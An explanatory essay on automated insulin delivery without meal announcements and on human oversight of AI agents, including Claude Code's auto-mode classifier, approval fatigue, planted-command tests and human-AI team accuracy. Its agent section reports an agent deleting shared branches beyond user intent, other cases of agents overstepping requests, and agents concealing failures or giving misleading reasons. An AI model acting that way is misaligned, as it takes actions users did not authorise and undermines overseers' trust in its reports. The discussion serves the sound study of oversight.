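| 6 | 110 | 110 | 53 |

Doctors usually want glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. When the wearer announces the meal, glucose stays in that range, but when the same dose comes an hour late, it spends nearly three hours above 180. The extra 1.5 units may look reasonable at two hours, when glucose is 230, but three-quarters of the first dose has yet to act. The pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered, and four hours later glucose is below 54 mg/dL, the level trials use to count serious lows.

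Real algorithms do better than this because they track insulin that has yet to act and respond sooner. OpenAPS, which people with diabetes and their families developed and published for anyone to use, gives a series of small boluses as soon as glucose climbs and cuts the background insulin to compensate. But it still has to estimate how much food the body has yet to absorb. One hour into the example, glucose has risen by 96 mg/dL, the same rise a 24-gram snack would produce once fully absorbed. The snack needs 2.4 units and the meal needs 6. If the pump gave 6 units for the snack, the extra 3.6 would lower glucose by a further 144 mg/dL, which would be very dangerous. The speed of the rise gives some clue to how much food is left to absorb, but the wearer can enter the size of the meal before eating.

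Another approach is to take one of the diabetes drugs that delay the emptying of the stomach, so that glucose rises more gradually and the insulin has time to take effect. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford doctor with type 1 diabetes, takes one of these drugs and uses OpenAPS. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) reports that he has kept his glucose in range 82 per cent of the time for three to four years without giving himself a bolus for a meal.

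### Trials without announcements

The first human trial of MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm tested it with and without meal announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used it for three consecutive three-week phases. They announced every meal in the first phase, none in the second, and only when they wanted to in the third. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 82.3 per cent of the time in the first phase, 73.8 per cent in the second and 76.7 per cent in the third. They therefore spent about two hours a day less in range when they announced no meals than when they announced every meal. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in every phase, so almost all of the lost time was spent with high glucose.

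Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the improvement in the third phase may have come partly from practice with the system. The participants were also unusually successful at managing their diabetes. Before the trial, they had spent about 83 per cent of their time in range on MiniMed's existing 780G system. Bellini concludes that Vivera's advance is in how it performs without announcements.

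The trial does not quite establish that, because nobody in it used the 780G without announcing meals. Medtronic (2026) published an analysis of 780G users who had skipped mealtime boluses, although the instructions require them to announce meals. With the recommended settings, they were in range for 76.3 per cent of the time on those days, slightly more than Vivera's users in their second phase. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 780G users were different people who chose when to skip, and they may have done so on days when they ate little. But the older 780G seems to handle unannounced meals better than its instructions imply, and measuring how much Vivera adds would require a trial of both algorithms in the same people.

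The randomised trial CLOSE IT, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller drop in time in range when people stopped announcing meals. Adults with type 1 diabetes first used an open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks. Then 36 were assigned to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. In the final fortnight, those who had stopped were in range 66 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who had continued. After adjustment for each group's starting level, those who had stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, or about half an hour a day. The uncertainty ran from about an hour and a half less per day to 25 minutes more. Lal and colleagues add that the two groups ate similar amounts of carbohydrate,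 so the people who stopped announcing do not seem to have limited the drop by eating less of it. However, the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

The two trials used different algorithms, which may explain some of the gap between half an hour and two hours. Vivera's participants were probably also better at announcing, since they had more time in range to lose by stopping than the people in CLOSE IT, whose glucose was in range only about 70 per cent of the time even with announcements. If so, the benefit of announcing depends on how reliably the wearer does it, and people who often forget or guess badly would lose little by stopping.

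FCL@Home, another randomised trial, supports the same conclusion. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* describes how people aged 14 to 60 used a fully closed-loop system for five days under supervision and a week at home. Their glucose stayed in range for about an hour and a half longer each day than with their usual pumps, some of which were automated. For people with an HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months) above 8 per cent, the gain was about three and a quarter hours. But most of the improvement came at night, when no one is announcing meals, so it may be due more to better control of background insulin than to how the system handled food.

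Wearers can also announce too much. In Pancreas4ALL, a trial that Lal and colleagues describe, 16 adolescents at a residential camp tried three methods for three days each: entering exact carbohydrate counts, describing their meals roughly, and announcing nothing. Time in range was about 80 to 83 per cent with all three. Time below 54 mg/dL averaged about 1 per cent with exact counts and zero with the other two methods. One possible reason is that a wearer who overestimates a meal gets too much insulin at once, whereas a pump that responds to rising glucose doses on some evidence that the food has arrived. The trial was small and lasted only nine days, so it can only suggest this.

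Full automation is easier to justify for people who do not already use a hybrid system. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control* reports a trial in which 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis spent 20 days on a fully closed-loop system and 20 days on their standard insulin treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8 per cent of the time on the closed-loop system and 37.7 per cent on standard treatment, a difference of about 3.6 hours a day. Because the trial compared automation with ordinary treatment, it cannot show how much announcing meals would have added.

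In January 2026, Lal and colleagues wrote that no commercial system had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements, and that people who wanted to stop announcing meals had to use OpenAPS. OpenAPS handles unannounced meals without machine learning, relying on settings that users and their clinicians tune. Commercial systems that don't need meal announcements are in development. MiniMed has finished enrolling people in the main trial of its fully closed-loop algorithm, according to MedTech Dive, and Insulet plans to apply for clearance in 2027.

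### What a fully closed loop must achieve

In October 2026, Breakthrough T1D, the type 1 diabetes organisation formerly called JDRF, published a consensus framework with Brynn Marks as first author. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains that the framework sets standards for results and does not prescribe the technology, so the same tests apply to a neural network and to a pump that delivers two hormones. Under the framework, a fully closed-loop system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and users must spend less than 1 per cent of the time with glucose below 54 mg/dL.

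The framework then sorts systems by time in tight range, between 70 and 140 mg/dL, because newer evidence links this measure more closely to damage to small blood vessels. A class 3 system must keep people in this range more than 50 per cent of the time, class 2 more than 70 per cent, and class 1 more than 90 per cent. People without diabetes spend 96 per cent of the time in tight range, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD-Asia 2025 Day #3 Highlights* (2025).

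Current systems are a long way from class 1. Spending 50 per cent of the time in tight range corresponds to roughly 70 per cent in the ordinary range, so Vivera without announcements would probably just reach class 3, and the system in CLOSE IT would narrowly miss it. The people in CLOSE IT who kept announcing would also have narrowly missed it, so a pump can do nearly as well without announcements as with them and still fall short of the framework's class 3 threshold. Close Concerns puts a two-hormone system at about 57 per cent in tight range, which would be class 3 at best.

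Besides glucose results, the standard requires trials to show that people who began with high distress or a poor quality of life improved meaningfully, and that people who were already doing well did not get worse. Isaacs notes that this guards against trials that recruit only very engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets. The requirement could be hard to meet, because some participants in FCL@Home reported a lower quality of life and less control and flexibility even though their glucose improved.

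The highest class, 1a, adds an exercise test in which the wearer must do 30 minutes of moderate activity without their glucose falling below 54 mg/dL. HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) explains that fear of low glucose keeps many people from exercising, but that only the top class has to pass the test because it is "somewhat aspirational". The test is gentler than much real exercise because it begins with glucose in tight range and at least two hours after any carbohydrate, when little mealtime insulin is still active. In FCL@Home's supervised sessions, glucose fell below 70 mg/dL and interrupted the workout in about one in five sessions, but never fell below 54. A pump could therefore pass the test even if its wearer had to stop exercising to eat.

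The framework also allows for people who may still want to dose for meals, as HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) reports. Some may want better glucose control. In the trials, Vivera's participants spent about 40 minutes more a day in range when they could announce meals at will than when they announced none, so someone about to eat a large plate of pasta has good reason to tell the pump in advance. Others may dislike handing over a task they have done well for years. Voluntary announcements are little burden, since wearers can skip them whenever they are tired or unsure what is in the food.

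### Removing a burden

A person who announces a meal gives the pump information that the sensor cannot yet detect. The pump does not need their permission or their judgement about what to do, so nothing of value would be lost if it could get the same information elsewhere. A doctor's decision about anticoagulants is different because the patient's own view of strokes and bleeding ought to affect it. Approving a purchase is also different because the pause gives the user a chance to prevent a mistake.

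Announcing meals is hard work, however. Three meals a day come to more than 1,000 announcements a year, each with a carbohydrate estimate, and Marks points out that today's systems also prompt wearers to report exercise and even sleep. Lal and colleagues report that young people in particular struggle to keep this up. So it makes sense for engineers to treat the wearer's involvement as a burden and try to remove it. The best reason to keep announcements is that they still give some people somewhat better glucose control, and that reason will weaken as algorithms, insulins and other drugs improve.

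Exercise will probably take longer to automate than meals. Activity makes the body use glucose faster and respond more strongly to insulin, so a dose that was right for lunch can become too large when the wearer goes for a run an hour later. At the March 2026 conference that Close Concerns covered, Lal called exercise the greatest remaining challenge. Motion sensors detect exercise imperfectly and may misjudge its intensity, and aerobic and anaerobic exercise affect glucose differently. Even a perfect sensor would detect the run only after it began, when the lunchtime insulin was already under the skin.

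Automating meals can make this problem worse. Lal and colleagues warn that people who no longer announce meals may struggle to remember to announce exercise, because they do it less often. The extra step may also discourage them from exercising at all.

The wearer also has to maintain the equipment by replacing the sensor and the tube, keeping the phone within range of the pump, and responding to alarms. If they change the sensor just after eating, the algorithm has no readings when they matter most. If the tube comes loose or stops working, the pump may record doses that never reach the body, and the wearer has to recognise the problem from glucose that stays high. In the dialysis trial, the one episode of severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period happened while the system was not operating. Wearers therefore still need to know how to manage their insulin without the algorithm,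 and they may get less practice as it improves.

When glucose falls too far, a pump that carries only insulin can stop delivering it, but the wearer has to eat or drink some sugar. Pumps that also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, could take over part of this task, though someone would then have to keep the pump supplied with both drugs.

Choosing the glucose target involves a preference as well as a fact. Vivera allows a target as low as 90 mg/dL, which may reduce long-term damage but leaves a smaller margin before a low. Most people in the trial kept it at 100, and a few chose a higher number. Software could recommend a target from someone's past readings, but a person who lives alone and fears a low during the night may reasonably want a higher one.

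## Approving and supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It can delete files, publish data or spend money, so developers have usually made it ask the user before it acts. Users approve nearly all of these requests. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, began using software to handle most approvals by default.

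### A coding task, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an AI coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a program's code. Some branches exist only on a programmer's own computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the shared branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

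The table compares approval of each action with auto mode, which replaced it as the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026.

| What the agent does | Approval of each action | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches the project's files | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edits the invoice code | Waits for the user | Goes ahead |
| Runs a command to test the change | Waits for the user | Goes ahead if a classifier allows it |
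| Deletes branches from the shared server | Waits for the user | Should stop, because the classifier should block it |

Under the older setting, the programmer sees each proposed edit or command, and the agent waits for her answer before doing anything. By Baum and Laux's test, she is in the loop for each of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents her from starting a large task and walking away.

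In auto mode, a second language model acts as the classifier, comparing each command with the user's instructions and a list of dangerous kinds of action. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The programmer can interrupt at any time, which puts her on the loop, but this works only if she is watching and the action is slow enough to stop, unlike deleting a branch, which takes only a moment.

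She can also ask the agent for a plan and approve it before any work begins. This takes one decision instead of dozens, and the plan describes the work in terms she can compare with what she wanted. But a plan that mentions only "removing old branches" leaves out whose branches they are, which is the detail that matters here.

Other coding agents have different rules for when a person must approve an action. According to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), OpenAI's Codex works inside a restricted area of the computer and asks for approval before acting outside it, while Cline lets users choose which categories of action need approval.

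### How often people approve and interrupt

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93 per cent. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, an attentive user would approve 97 per cent of them, so these high rates don't show that people have stopped reading the requests. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of plans. Many of these users probably just want the work done another way, but they seem to have read the plan.

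By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off all approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Nearly half of users had written standing permissions, most of which were broad enough to allow almost any command.

A better test of attention is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

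The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on her own code, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Even so, people would have to be more than six times as vigilant on their own projects to match the software.

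The testers also caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. They refused only 6 of those 116, about 5 per cent, compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode caught, about 15 per cent. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects.

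People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In a study of usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

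Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents the change as growing trust, combined with a readiness to step in when something looks unusual. But users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse when the agent asks. The extra interruptions may only replace some of those refusals, in which case users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop without supervising more closely. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that some people may just be adjusting a strict default to suit their preferences. People who dislike giving up control may also quit long before their 750th session.

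Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Most users still do not leave the agent alone for long. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

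### Why oversight may wear people out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires. They begin with the user's double role. A programmer who wants an agent to fix her invoices is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe, and every minute she spends checking delays the result. This part of the argument follows from how companies design the products, so it needs little further evidence.

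She also cannot read everything, because an agent produces reasoning, plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. Some systems add messages between several agents. Passi, Shipi Dhanorkar and Mihaela Vorvoreanu found that experienced software developers who used agents relied on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but neither would reveal a command that was missing from the plan and did not make any test fail.

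Repeated requests then dull attention, an effect Anthropic and others call approval fatigue. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user gets 100 requests a day, a dangerous one will appear about once every two working weeks. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take more than half an hour a day. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is the clearest measurement of this effect in people using an agent, but it covers single sessions, so it cannot show whether their attention recovers after a night's sleep.

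The last step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that people lose skill through long use. Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so any such effect would have plenty of time to build up. This is also the step where Mitchell and colleagues rely most on evidence from other kinds of automation. They cite research on doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, students who use chatbots, and brain activity in people who write essays with a language model. For coding agents, they have mainly personal accounts from users who found the work dull or felt distant from their own code. This evidence makes skill loss plausible among agent users but doesn't measure it.

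In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The same worry applies to someone whose insulin pump fails after years of working well. Her argument applies only partly to AI agents. Bainbridge's operators had to run a process themselves, often quickly, whereas a programmer who gets a suspicious request from an agent can leave it unanswered while she looks into it. Refusing a command also takes less skill than writing the program would have, but she still has to understand the code well enough to notice that something may be wrong.

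Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could make agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train their models on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. They describe this feedback loop as possible and do not claim to have observed it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The February usage data suggest that people do adapt, by approving less and interrupting more, but nobody knows whether they catch as many mistakes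 this way.

### When experts follow the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring, a related tendency, is staying close to the first number or opinion one hears. Both were known before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people are too few to establish much about experts in general. In another experiment, altered listing prices swayed estate agents' judgements as much as students', but the professionals mostly denied it.

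Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, tested whether something similar happens with agents. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end an advice programme for farmers. The analysis required four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

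The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched a coin flip half the time. If the agent settled a share *d* of the choices and the specialists made the rest independently, then

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86

so *d* = 0.72. The coin therefore decided roughly seven choices in ten. When specialists had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports.

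Neither option was wrong, so this is not automation bias in the strict sense. A busy analyst who hears an honest case for a reasonable method may sensibly accept it, but her agreement then no longer counts as a second opinion. On their own, the agent's preferences in the four choices predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, though, and the effect of the agent's preference about the recommendation itself was small enough to be due to chance.

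Only 15 per cent of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77 per cent repeated at least one of its arguments. People who are asked why they chose a method normally give their reason, not the name of whoever suggested it, so KIberblick's headline that the experts followed the agent without noticing goes too far. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a manager reading the explanations could not have told how much of the reasoning came from the agent, and about half the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

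The trial has clear limits. It used one artificial task, the participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, which matters little for an effect as large as 86 per cent but more for the borderline results. Ordinary agents also are not told to argue for one side, but they do have preferences. Without that instruction, the agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, so many teams using it could reach the same conclusion and mistake that for independent agreement.

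Working without the agent would have been a poor solution. Serious flaws appeared in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. In this trial the agent was very good at the technical work, and the experts left most of the decisions to it as well. The usual assumption, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), is that the agent does the technical work while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

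Expertise may still help people who use it to check an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. The study cannot show that delegation caused the errors, because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate.

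### Errors that people catch

Human reviewers have stopped serious mistakes. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and some came from sessions where an employee had refused the action. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 2026 incident in which a reviewer stopped an unauthorized change. These cases show that people can catch errors, but not how often they do, because errors that nobody notices aren't recorded.

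The classifier let through 17 per cent of the 52 cases, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to correct this fault but found no fix that did more good than harm.

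The user has an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant. Anthropic accepts that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review of risky changes to systems that customers are using. The experiment on testers doesn't contradict this, because an alert programmer who knows her own system may well do better than the classifier even though a hired tester on the fiftieth request does much worse.

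### Remedies for weak oversight

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. An agent can finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, or it can stop only for irreversible actions. Software can check the rest. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, but no experiment has compared the two by hiding the same dangerous action in each.

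Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction for the decisions that remain. The user might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's, or name the assumption her approval rests on. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar measures in 2021 and found that they reduced people's overreliance on AI advice, but users may like such systems less. Their study concerned advice on single decisions, not agents. In the trial with the farming data, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77 per cent of the choices. Having users record a view first would address this weakness, but would be too burdensome 100 times a day.

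Reviewers also need information that does not depend on the agent's account, since agents sometimes conceal failures or give misleading reasons for what they did. Anthropic has tested a version of this idea with a software classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The classifier performed worse when engineers included them. One drawback of leaving them out is that the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. A human reviewer could similarly see the command and a list of the files or people it would affect before reading the agent's justification. It is untested whether this would help people as it helped the classifier.

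A company can plant known errors to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to measure how well screeners perform. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command tested users of an agent in a similar way, and showed that the method can reveal failing attention. It did not test whether people become more careful once they know that some requests are fake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

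Research on attention and older automation supports rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks and having people regularly work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of rest during long periods of watching and of moving tasks back and forth between people and machines, but no trial of these measures with people who supervise agents. Breaks and rotation seem a reasonable response to a decline within a session like the one in Anthropic's experiment. The case for practice without AI is more speculative, because it depends on a loss of skill that nobody has yet measured in agent supervisors.

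Thomas Herrmann of Ruhr University Bochum instead asks designers to make it easier for people to step in. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the system resumes. In one of his examples, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it while a group of children passes, briefly take the controls to avoid the soil around a tree, or have it turn back sooner just this once. An emergency stop, by contrast, would end the parking altogether. Because an intervention expires by itself, the driver doesn't have to remember to restore the normal setting.

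For Claude Code, this might mean letting the programmer pause the deletion of branches while the invoice work continues, or forbid changes to the shared server for the next hour. Herrmann wants the system to suggest such options and to let the user reverse an intervention that turns out badly. He also argues that if people constantly have to step in, the company should replace or reconfigure the system instead of relying on their vigilance. He offers design principles with worked examples but reports no trial of whether people with these controls prevent more harm. The controls would let the programmer act faster on a suspicion, but she would still have to notice that the agent was about to delete her colleagues' branches.

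## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

People usually do better with an AI's help than without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the person and the AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the pair does better than either alone, the result is called complementarity.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term "synergy" when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and "augmentation" for the weaker result in which they do better than the person alone. Suppose doctors get 75 per cent of a set of cases right alone, and 85 per cent with an AI that gets 90 per cent right alone. Together they score 10 points higher than the doctors alone but 5 points lower than the AI alone. A study that only compares doctors with and without the AI would not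 show that the AI does better alone.

### When a reviewer improves on the AI

In the simplest arrangement, the AI answers first and a person decides whether to keep its answer. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *w* the rate at which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and *r* the rate at which the person repairs a wrong one. The final right answers are the AI's right answers that the person left alone, plus the mistakes the person repaired:

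team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

An AI that is right in 90% of cases (*a* = 0.90) gets 900 of 1,000 right and 100 wrong. If a person changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones (*w* = 0.05) and corrects 40% of the wrong ones (*r* = 0.40), they spoil 45 answers and correct 40. The team ends with 895 right answers, five fewer than the AI alone. The person is eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the person still spoils more answers than they correct.

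The team beats the AI when the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *aw*, or equivalently *r* > *w* × *a*/(1 − *a*)

In the example, the break-even repair rate is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. It rises steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers per wrong one | Repair rate needed if the person spoils 5% of right answers | Repair rate needed if the person spoils 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
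| 70% | 2.3 | 12% | 2% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible | 99% |

A person who accepts everything has *w* = 0 and *r* = 0, so the team scores the same as the AI. Automation bias therefore cannot by itself make the team do worse than the AI in this arrangement, although it can make the team do worse than a person who is better than the AI. The team does worse than the AI only if the person overrides it with too little skill.

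Correcting a mistake can also take more than noticing it. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among hundreds.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, shows how much the result depends on the person's own skill at the task. Participants from the same pool judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. On hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the pair scored 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the pair scored 90 per cent, which was better than either alone.

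The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 birds, and people raised its score by 17, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 (63 per cent), and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. On hotel reviews, people would have matched the pair's score by reversing the AI's answer at random about 9 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The two scores fit this explanation, but other differences between the tasks could also have produced them.

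### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, each the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that results from experiments with different measures could be combined. The pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23.

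The average combines two opposite results. The pair beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a more accurate AI leaves the person fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly change.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by an effect size of 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, pairs did better by 0.19. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was larger than chance would easily explain. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits pairs because it mixes parts that need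 insight with routine parts that the AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

That arrangement accounts for more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied. Their result therefore applies mainly to AI in the loop, and much less to other ways of combining people and machines. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either alone, but with only four effect sizes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

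Comparing the combination with the better of the two alone is also somewhat harsh. If a person and an AI are equally good, luck will put one ahead in an experiment, and the higher score will slightly overstate how well either does alone. An organisation choosing a system also may not know beforehand which is better. But these points matter mainly when the two perform similarly, since there is little doubt about which to choose when an AI clearly outperforms people.

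### Pairs that use generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that output a label. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and will repeat this as new studies appear. The first release contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

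The pattern is the same, with pairs beating people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but falling short of the better of the two by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than the 2024 figure of 0.23, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 when eight experiments with outlying results are excluded. It is also based on only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers still measure whether AI helps people without measuring whether people help the AI, and fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

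The automated method adds uncertainty. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model from another company agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. The second model found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can suggest that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

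The newer analysis differs from the older one on how people and AI divide the work. Pairs that split a task into parts did better, both against people alone and against the better of the person and the AI. This is only an association, and the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. An example shows why splitting a task could help. Suppose an AI gets 97 per cent of 800 ordinary cases right and 62 per cent of 200 odd ones, or 900 out of 1,000. A person gets 85 per cent of both kinds right, or 850. If the person takes only the odd cases, the team gets 776 + 170 = 946 right, more than either alone, even though the person is less accurate than the AI overall. The person does not handle the ordinary cases and so cannot introduce errors there. As with the hand-over rule, the difficulty is telling the two kinds of case apart.

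The design of the experiments may also explain the poor average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies behind the 2024 result and finds that most never told participants whether their answers were right, so participants could not learn when the AI fails. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better teamwork. On average, pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when participants got both feedback and the AI's explanations, but fell short of the better one when they got explanations without feedback.

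This is a fair criticism, because a person who works with the same AI for months could learn a lot about its faults. The average result still stands for now, since the studies with feedback also differed from the others in other ways, and the paper recommends experiments that vary the feedback directly. Many real jobs also give little feedback. A doctor in an emergency department may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

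### An AI against doctors

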